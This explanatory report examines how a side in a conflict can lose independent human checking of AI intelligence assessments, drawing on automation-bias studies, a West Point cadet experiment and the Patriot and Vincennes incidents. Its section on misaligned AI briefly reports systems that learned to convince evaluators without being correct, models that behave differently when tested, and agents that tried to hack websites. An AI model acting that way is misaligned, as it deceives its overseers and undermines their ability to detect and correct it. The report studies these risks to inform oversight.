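# How a side in a conflict can lose the ability to check AI intelligence

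## What is an independent human check on AI intelligence, and what does it need?

An intelligence assessment is a reasoned judgement about a rival's capabilities, intentions or actions, which analysts draw from the information that spies, satellites and listening posts collect. Every faction needs these assessments. A faction here means any side in a conflict that makes its own decisions, whether it is a state, an alliance, an army or a party to a civil war. People used to do nearly all the work of producing assessments, but AI systems now do a growing share. A faction that relies on these systems needs a way to find out when they are wrong. One way is an independent human check, in which people answer the same question without the AI. This takes trained staff and several other things that a faction can lose without noticing.

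### From collection to decision

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, an official guide to the country's 18 intelligence organisations, sets the work out in six steps. Political leaders decide what they want to know. Agencies then collect: satellites take pictures, antennas pick up signals, officers meet human sources. At this point the material is "raw" intelligence, which nobody has examined closely. Processing puts it into a form that people can use, for instance by decoding and translating messages. In analysis, specialists weigh the material, add context and alternative explanations, and write "finished" intelligence, which then goes to political leaders and commanders. Evaluation, the sixth step, runs alongside the others. A finished product may rest on a single kind of collection, such as intercepted signals, or it may be "all-source", the term in ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*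 for work that draws on every kind available. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies.)

AI is now used in most of these steps, beginning with collection. In May 2026 the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, said its fleet had grown by more than 200 satellites in a few years and would outgrow what human operators can manage. AI helps plan what the satellites look at, and onboard software recognises things in real time.

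In processing, the pressure comes from the volume of material. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, expects AI to do work that takes days or weeks "much faster". A 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes an NSA program that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can focus on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts. For pictures, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has a system named Maven, which directs analysts to "abnormal or significant activity", according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*.

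AI is also moving into analysis. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the CIA plans AI "coworkers" that will help draft key judgments. Some products reach readers without going through an analyst. In Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, NGA's then director, Frank Whitworth, described products that carry the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), with a note on whether software read the image or sent out the result, and that circulate at the highest levels of government. Leaders can also ask an AI directly. In NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), an account of a University of Virginia conference, AI governance researcher Rebecca Hersman warned that decision makers who lose patience with opaque agency conclusions may turn to their own language models for advice.

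By the time an analyst starts assessing the evidence, software may have selected what the satellite photographed, which calls to translate and which pictures to show first. This selection can happen before any AI has produced an assessment.

### Misaligned AI, and why a faction might use one it suspects

A misaligned AI pursues goals other than those its users or developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Or the AI may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and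 went to the old spot. A misaligned system might give false information or conceal what it has done, and both should worry anyone who depends on it for intelligence.

None of this requires consciousness or malice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), adds that many of the most alarming examples come from stress tests, in which researchers deliberately set up a conflict. Some examples now come from outside such tests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that misaligned AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

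A side at war might use an AI system that it suspects is misaligned, partly because the suspicion is hard to settle and could last the whole war. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, from models in ordinary use, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), experts disagree on whether anyone would detect a misaligned AI before it was in charge. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) calls complete assurance of alignment "arguably impossible" for military systems in open-ended settings.

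Giving up the AI has immediate and obvious drawbacks, since the rival keeps its own systems and intercepts pile up unread. A misaligned AI may also have a good record because it is right about nearly everything. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that time pressure and scarcity in smaller wars could push factions to deploy systems hastily, and that a state worn down by a long conflict might replace people with AI in intelligence and decision-making. They call this the most speculative part of their work. It depends on such factions obtaining highly capable AI, and they acknowledge that the effect could reverse where AI supports human staff and effective oversight survives.

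AI companies are better evidence. They know the problem as well as anyone, and they are not fighting a war. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues describe them handing more and more of their own research to AI agents under competitive pressure, though they cannot guarantee that the agents are aligned.

A faction can lose its human check on AI without any misalignment, though misalignment makes the loss more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. A faction that cannot check its AI is partway to the passive form, even if the AI behaves well.

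### Five requirements

An independent human check is an assessment that people make of the same question as the AI, without relying on its output, its selection of evidence or its framing. The framing matters because an analyst who tries to work out *when* the rival will attack has already accepted the AI's judgement that it will.

To produce such a check, a faction needs:

- people with the skill to judge the question;
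- access to raw information that the AI has not filtered;
- methods that work without the AI;
- enough time before the decision;
- the standing to be heard.

Together these make up its analytic capacity. Some AI assessments may be impossible for any human to check, but this report is about how a faction loses an ability its people once had.

Most of these requirements predate AI. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the American rules for analysts to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress ordered common standards. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), requires yearly training. Analysts must draw on all available sources, distinguish information from judgement, consider alternative hypotheses and deliver in time for the reader to act. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*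 cites Sherman Kent, a veteran of America's wartime intelligence service, who considered analysis useless if it came too late.

The standards also protect standing. Significant differences in judgement, such as those between two agencies, should reach the people who will use the assessment, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. But the standards do not mention AI. They have no rule for disagreements between an analyst and a machine, and they do not require methods that still work when the machine is off.

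Research on the oversight of AI in general has produced a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes these more plainly as being able to influence the system, knowing enough about it and about what an intervention would do, being able to act autonomously and stay attentive, and meaning to do the job well. Causal power is close to standing. Epistemic access covers skill, raw information and methods, which need separate entries in intelligence work because a faction can lose one and keep the other two. Intention is not listed separately among the five, but an analyst who expects to be punished for contradicting the system has little standing and may soon stop trying.

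An invented case shows how the five depend on one another. One evening, a state's AI system reports that the neighbouring state will attack within two days. It cites forty of the two million items that came in that week, including reports of fuel trucks near the border, cancelled leave, and blood supplies on their way to field hospitals. The president must decide by morning whether to strike first, and a senior analyst must sign the assessment before it reaches the president. In fact, the neighbour is holding an exercise. The AI left out the items that show this: the artillery shells are still in their depots, and the reservists needed for an invasion are at home for the harvest.

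Suppose the analyst lacks only the skill. She joined after the AI was introduced and has never had to tell an exercise from a mobilisation herself. She can read all two million items, but she doesn't think to look for shells. If she instead had twenty years of experience but could see only the forty items, she would ask about the shells straight away but get no answer, because the picture of the depots is not among them.

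Even if she can access the archive, she still has to search it. If the only translation and image-search tools run on the same AI, its ranking determines what she finds, and her search can seem to confirm the original mistake. With her own tools she could do the job properly in two days, but morning is six hours away. Even if she finishes by midnight, the procedure may let her approve the AI's answer but not submit a different one, or the president's staff may see her as slowing the system down. In either case, her page about the shells goes unused.

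In each version the president receives an assessment with a human signature on it.

Real cases are less clear-cut because each requirement can be partly met. An analyst who sees an unfiltered tenth of the archive might still find the depots. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* likewise notes that some settings need less knowledge or power than others. But more of one requirement seldom makes up for the absence of another. Extra days do not help an analyst who cannot see the pictures. Access can also fail before pictures reach the archive. If software decides where a satellite points and what it sends down, there may be no picture of the depots to find.

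### Approval, review and separate judgement

The analyst's signature is an independent check only if she reached her own judgement from the raw material before comparing it with the AI's. It could instead mean that she approved the assessment for others to use, or that she reviewed the AI's reasoning and evidence for faults.

Officials who promise human checking often mean something less than an independent check. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in 2026 that the models' output "will always require that human to double-, triple-check", according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. He said the purpose was to comply with the law. Checking for compliance is worthwhile, but it can miss a false assessment.

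To allow a much deeper review, McMahon, himself a government analyst, wants any AI tool to cite its source documents, so that the analyst can open the originals and recreate the finding. He also wants the tool to keep facts apart from characterisation. In his example, a surveillance report on a suspected spy, the tool should list that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over, rather than state only that he drove "evasively". A reader who has the details can consider whether the man was lost. But an assessment with accurate citations can still be wrong because of what it omits. In the border case, the same review would confirm that all forty items were real and fairly described, but it would not reveal the shells.

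Review is even weaker when the AI is misaligned. Reviewers rely partly on how convincing an answer is, and the systems in the feedback experiment had become more convincing to the people who judged their answers. There is also too much material for people to read. According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after further filtering and AI-written summaries. Even if people read those 50 carefully, AI has chosen what they see.

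An analyst who is supposed to make a separate judgement can end up only reviewing the AI's conclusion, without anyone having decided on the change. An analyst who reads the AI's conclusion first will struggle to put it out of mind, because people tend to rely on machine advice more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. The analyst should therefore write down their own conclusion before reading the AI's and comparing the two.

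A separate human judgement can still be wrong, as the 2002 estimate on Iraq was. It is useful to a faction because a person working from different evidence, by different methods, will tend to make different mistakes from the AI. If the two agree, that is some evidence that they are right. But if the analyst started from the AI's forty items, their agreement is close to one opinion counted twice. If they disagree, the president at least knows before morning that somebody should go and look at the depots.

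## Why do people accept wrong machine advice, and do soldiers do so less?

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of watching a plane's instruments. Two early researchers, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, defined it in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people take a mental shortcut by looking at the machine's answer instead of the evidence.

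People also reject automated advice that is correct, a tendency called algorithm aversion. This can do as much damage as accepting wrong advice. A president who ignores a true warning of an attack, for example, may be no better off than one who acts on a false warning.

### How a reliable aid leads people into error

Automation bias usually starts with a system that is right most of the time. People who double-check it rarely find errors, and each check takes attention away from other work, so they start checking less. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on this decline in checking, which they call complacency. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

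As people check the system less often, they rely on its output instead of looking for other evidence. This usually does no harm because the output is right. When it is wrong, people may act on false information or a bad recommendation, which psychologists call an error of commission. They may also miss something because the system did not report it, which is an error of omission. The analyst in the border case could make both errors at once. She could sign a false warning of an attack and never ask about the artillery shells because none of the AI's forty items mentions them.

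*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew eight short flights on a simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and press other buttons when a gauge moved into its red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so they could catch every mistake by glancing at another part of the screen.

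Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the map or the gauges contradicted every one, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The participants followed the aid's mistakes even though they thought it less reliable than it was. On average, they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. A faction that suspects its AI therefore can't count on suspicion alone to keep its analysts alert.

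The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who did not. An organisation that looked only at the average would have missed the new mistakes.

A second person made no measurable difference to either kind of error in a follow-up study, in which 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not reduce errors either, but training that described the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission. If the same holds for intelligence work, having a second person sign off on an assessment protects less against error than it seems to.

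Skitka considered two explanations for errors of commission. People might not look at the other instruments, or they might look but give the machine's reading more weight. An analyst who never opened the archive needs a reason to open it, but more access will not help her if she saw the picture of the depots and decided that the AI must know better. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), a review of 35 experiments, Romeo and Conti think that both failures occur. Part of the bias comes from limits on attention and memory, and part from a general preference for saving mental effort.

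Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research on decision-support systems, software that sorts information or recommends actions while a human formally decides. Most studies found that these systems improved performance overall. But wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very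 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them had the training to check the suggestions and could see the same images as the supposed AI.

### Why a more accurate system can let more errors through

Romeo and Conti say that higher accuracy can make automation bias more likely because it strengthens people's trust. Part of the evidence comes from an earlier review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The review reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Users who see an aid fail now and then have a reason to keep checking it.

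A more accurate system can lead to better or worse decisions, depending on how much less carefully people check it. The number of mistakes that reach a decision maker is the number of wrong outputs multiplied by the share that people fail to catch. Greater accuracy reduces the number of wrong outputs but can increase the share that people miss. In an invented example, an AI gets 100 of 1,000 assessments wrong and analysts catch 70 of them, so 30 get through. A better version gets only 50 wrong, but the analysts check less carefully and catch just 15, so 35 get through. If they had caught 25, only 25 would have got through, and the faction would have been better off despite the laxer checking.

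The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, which may be wrong for a misaligned AI. Thousands of accurate reports on ship movements and radio traffic could make analysts less vigilant before the one report where the AI's goals differ from theirs.

People may also be more likely to accept wrong advice when it is hard to check, but the evidence is mixed. Romeo and Conti report that Lyell and Coiera's review linked harder verification to more undue trust. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found errors of both omission and commission when people prescribed medicines with a computer aid, but task complexity made no difference.

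Trust can also fall too far. Romeo and Conti note that a system's failures, especially the first, can badly erode trust. A faction whose AI makes one conspicuous mistake early in a war might go from checking its output too little to ignoring its good warnings.

### The West Point experiment

Most of this research involved students, pilots or medical staff. The first direct experimental evidence from a military group built on a larger survey of civilians. That survey, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and could then change their answer.

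People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so a switch could be a mistake or a correction. These rates therefore measure how much people relied on the AI, and only roughly how often it misled them.

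In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers thought officers might rely on machines more than civilians do because they expect to fight at high speed, or that their training might make them more careful.

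Each participant learned to tell two kinds of aircraft apart by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft. The first five test rounds were easier than the last five, in which one of the three features was completely hidden. In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received advice from a supposed AI or a supposed human analyst, and could then keep or change their answer. The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in training.

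Kahn and colleagues counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

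The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all rounds, including the half or so in which the advice was right. The rates in the last row are higher because they count only rounds in which the advice was wrong. They are also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

Kahn and colleagues describe the 45% in the third row as algorithm aversion, but it does not show that nearly half of the cadets distrusted the AI. Participants counted as following the advice only if they switched answers. A participant who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed, and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. About half the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds means that people kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten rounds with correct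 advice. Many of them must have been right already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The cadets were no more willing than the public to take good advice.

The same counting rule makes the cadets' low error rate more impressive, because only someone whose first answer was right could switch to a wrong one. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. So the cadets probably started with more correct answers, yet they switched to wrong ones less often.

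Taking a tested system's advice was reasonable for a civilian who was more or less guessing. But neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group a person belonged to. Something else about the cadets made the difference, possibly their military training, the way West Point selects them, or how seriously they took the exercise. Kahn and colleagues think the training is a likely reason but say they cannot prove it.

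The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials. They switched their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, whether it was a machine or a human. The comparison group hardly distinguished between well-tested advisers and those still in training. Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but less likely to think it was more accurate than humans.

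Some evidence suggests that future officers accept wrong machine advice less often than civilians do, but it has clear limits. The experiment tested cadets rather than commanders, and misidentifying an aircraft put no lives at risk. Cadets took part for a bonus worth 0.1% of their course points. Only 20 of their 516 rounds ended in the error being compared. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the task needs no technical knowledge and most people still know little about AI, but they did not retest the public. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, since participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

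### Patriot and Vincennes

By the late 1980s the US Army and Navy had similar air-defence systems, which they came to run in nearly opposite ways. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and help identify them. Both can fire without human input, though a human can stop them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares what happened when each service made a mistake.

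During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for enemies, and three people died. Army guidance from the year before had made automatic engagement the default, because crews have so little time to decide when a ballistic missile is incoming. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews further reason to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator confirmed the engagement after the system had misidentified its target. One researcher later wrote that such a system, when operated by badly trained staff, is "de facto a fully automated system".

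Patriot is the standard military example of too much trust in a machine, though trust was only part of the problem. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and found both human and technical failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating rules. An operator who wanted to question the system's output might have had trouble doing so in time.

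The Navy taught its AEGIS crews to rely more on their own judgement. Several sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe could well be faulty.

That approach did not prevent a much deadlier mistake in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during the Iran–Iraq War, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark.

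In their West Point paper, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion and write that the crew rejected the system's output. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The sailors trusted the machine too little if they read the screen and disbelieved it. But if they expected an attack and never took in what the screen showed, more trust in AEGIS might not have saved the airliner. In either case they overrode a system that was right, so a human who overrides a machine is not necessarily checking it independently.

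The two disasters also show that an organisation can build either habit into its routines. The Patriot operators did what their drills and default settings had prepared them to do. Equally skilled replacements would probably have done little better with the same drills and settings.

### From identifying aircraft to assessing a rival

Whether people should trust a machine depends on how well it does the job. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example in which they should. The Navy tells F/A-18 fighter pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer is safer than even an elite pilot. A navy can compare the computer with pilots over many launches. Wars seldom start, so nobody has a comparable record of how often an AI is right when it predicts one.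 For the same reason, nobody can use the 8.3% and 18.2% from the West Point comparison to estimate how often a president's staff would accept a false warning.

Checking was also unusually easy in the rounds that Kahn and colleagues used to count errors, because the picture and the guide contained everything a participant needed. Judging whether a neighbour is mobilising or holding an exercise is more like the harder rounds, in which a decisive feature was not visible. Kahn and colleagues excluded those rounds because no participant could have verified the advice by eye. Horowitz and Kahn included them and found that people were somewhat more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds than in the easier ones.

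Automation bias also affects slower work, such as strategic assessments, which usually allow more than a few seconds. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, published in 2026, cites a randomised trial in which physicians used a language model to help with diagnosis. Their reasoning showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, also from 2026, describes an experiment in which Ong and colleagues gave clinicians difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The clinicians felt more confident with the AI and found the work easier, even in cases where they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification. If an intelligence analyst became overconfident in the same way, a president who asked how sure she was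 would get a misleading answer.

Fluent, assured language may make people more likely to accept wrong advice, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. There is better evidence on when people defer too much. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a finding by Heudel and colleagues that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure. Preparations for a surprise attack are such a case, because they are rare and a competent attacker will keep them ambiguous.

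Organisations can make the same mistake over a much longer period, without the pressure of having to identify an aircraft in seven seconds. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement because of a faulty accounting system. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita count this as automation bias, although the system used no AI. People preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves, despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault.

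An intelligence assessment normally passes through several people, any of whom might catch a mistake, but they can end up discussing it less when a machine supplies the answer. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, described NASA experiments with flight crews in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. When electronic checklists gave crews wrong cues, the crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less among themselves before deciding. Hay adds that commanders may have a career reason to defer to AI, because they may look reckless if they follow their own judgement and are wrong, whereas if they follow the AI they can say they used the most advanced tool available. He thinks combat stress will add to these pressures, but says nobody yet knows how automation bias will appear in army units at war.

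Leaders may also want a particular answer, unlike participants in an experiment. A cadet has no reason to want a drawing of an aircraft to be hostile, but a president may have spent years warning of the neighbour's aggression, or may have staked a career on making peace with it. Romeo and Conti describe research in which people relied too much on AI models when the output matched their own views and too little when it could have corrected them. This was most likely when people were confident in their own judgement and understood little about AI. The same leader could therefore accept a false warning that fits their beliefs and dismiss a true one that does not. An average rate of trust in AI would not show this, because the two mistakes would partly cancel out.

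The evidence is thinnest on errors of omission, which may matter most for intelligence. The students in Skitka's study missed events that the machine did not announce, even though the gauges were in plain view and they knew what a red zone meant. An analyst whose AI has picked forty items out of two million has no comparable display of what the AI left out.

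## What do time pressure and fast AI output do to human checking?

In the border case, the analyst has until morning to decide whether to sign. A deadline like that can weaken her check in two ways. Time pressure may make her rely on the AI more than she otherwise would, though psychologists have tested this with mixed results. A proper check may also take longer than she has, in which case she can't finish it, however careful and sceptical she is.

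### Do hurried people rely on machines more?

It would make sense for people to rely more on a machine when they are rushed, because their own judgement gets worse with less time to look while the machine's answer stays as good as it was. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), Rice, Keller and colleagues asked volunteers to find targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and harmed them when it was not. Rice's group had published similar work in *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008).

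In a related study by Rice and Keller, people with plenty of time showed algorithm aversion. They tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid alone. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, found that time pressure helped only when the target was hard to find.

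Other experiments found no such increase. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. When the automated advice came before people looked at the image, less time made them less accurate, whether or not they had the aid. When the advice came after they had looked, time pressure reduced accuracy only for people without the aid.

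Later papers cite these results for opposite conclusions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites them as a case in which hurried people relied on automation less. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) associates them with too much reliance, because participants accepted many wrong recommendations. The main results concern accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about reliance. Still, hurried people's accuracy fell when the advice came first, which should not have happened if they had simply followed a highly reliable aid.

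In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), from the same laboratory, gave 45 volunteers either 5 or 10 seconds to find guns and knives in X-ray images. The volunteers could see only a small part of each image at a time, through a window they moved with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much they had searched. They also had an automated aid that was right 85% of the time. Volunteers given 5 seconds were right in 83.7% of cases, compared with 90.4% for those given 10 seconds, but they showed no sign of depending more on the aid.

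Rieger and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Rice's partly because Rice's much harsher time limits may have forced people to depend on the aid. The luggage task was also fairly easy, and people did slightly better without the aid, so they had little reason to follow it.

They also found that people under time pressure searched less of an image before concluding that it contained no weapon, and missed more of the weapons that were there. Having the aid also led people to stop sooner when there was nothing to find. An analyst looking for evidence against an attack could make the same mistake by deciding after a short search that no such evidence exists.

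### Recent experiments and military tasks

Two recent studies tested whether hurried people accept more of a machine's mistakes, the question that matters most for human checking. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people saw pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged from memory whether both showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own answer.

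They changed their answers in 17.7% of cases after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look. The higher rate may not reflect greater trust in the system, because their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch.

When the system was wrong, seeing its answer reduced people's accuracy by 44% after a 2-second look, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10 seconds. The differences between viewing times were not statistically significant, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with an easier test had also found no significant effect. People who had been guessing switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for people who had been sure.

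Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue image were cancerous. The participants judged 20 images on their own, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The study used a real AI, which did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

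The researchers counted how often experts moved from the right side of a medically important threshold, 25% cancerous cells, to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time. But the mistakes were larger under time pressure. In these cases, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

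Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far experts moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. If an expert's own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%, the final answer would rise from 29.6% to 30.8%. This shift is small, and some of it could be ordinary inconsistency, since the experts had made their own estimates two weeks earlier. The larger mistakes come from only 19 cases at each speed. The AI still improved the experts' estimates overall, and time pressure harmed their accuracy less when they had its help.

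In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft found clearer harm from time pressure. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice, with either 12 or 25 seconds for each decision. Those given 12 seconds used the advice less accurately, and Salatino and colleagues report that they also caught fewer of its mistakes.

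Experiments with military tasks have not settled how time pressure affects human checking. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, match missiles to missions. A computer could propose a workable plan, though usually not the best one. One version of the task gave participants a comfortable five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds that people used the computer doubled under pressure. Yet several said afterwards that they should have used it when the orders changed but had been too pressed to think straight, so time pressure can also keep people from using a machine that would help them.

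Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants operated a simulated drone and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. Only the scenario, such as whether civilians were at risk, measurably changed how often they attacked. The researchers had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI and choose differently as a result. Participants did feel less responsible when they had the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without it and 69 with it, and ratings were also slightly lower when they had less time. Someone who feels less responsible for a decision may check it less carefully, but the experiment did not test that.

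### What might explain the disagreement?

Some of these experiments measure how often people call on a computer, while others measure whether they accept its mistakes. Relying more on a good aid when time is short can be the right choice. But the evidence suggests that haste does some harm to people's ability to catch errors. Tatasciore and Loft found that it makes them worse at this. Hua and colleagues saw a pattern in that direction, which could be chance, and Rosbach and colleagues found larger mistakes but no more of them.

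People seem most likely to rely more on an aid when time is very short, the task is hard and the aid clearly does better than they do. A wartime warning could meet the first two conditions. It could also meet the third, but people may not know how reliably the AI predicts attacks.

The order of work may matter too. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage study, the aid made up for lost time only when people had looked for themselves first. That fits the rule that an analyst should write down a conclusion before reading the AI's. But forming a separate view takes time. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that kinds of AI help that require more thought can reduce overreliance but take longer to use. An organisation in a hurry therefore has a reason to drop these safeguards.

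Most of these experiments gave people seconds, whereas an intelligence assessment may take hours or days. In *Offloading Score* (2026), researchers gave programmers one or four hours to build web applications with AI tools. But they assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used the two deadlines to test a new measure of reliance, so the study cannot independently show that the effect exists over hours.

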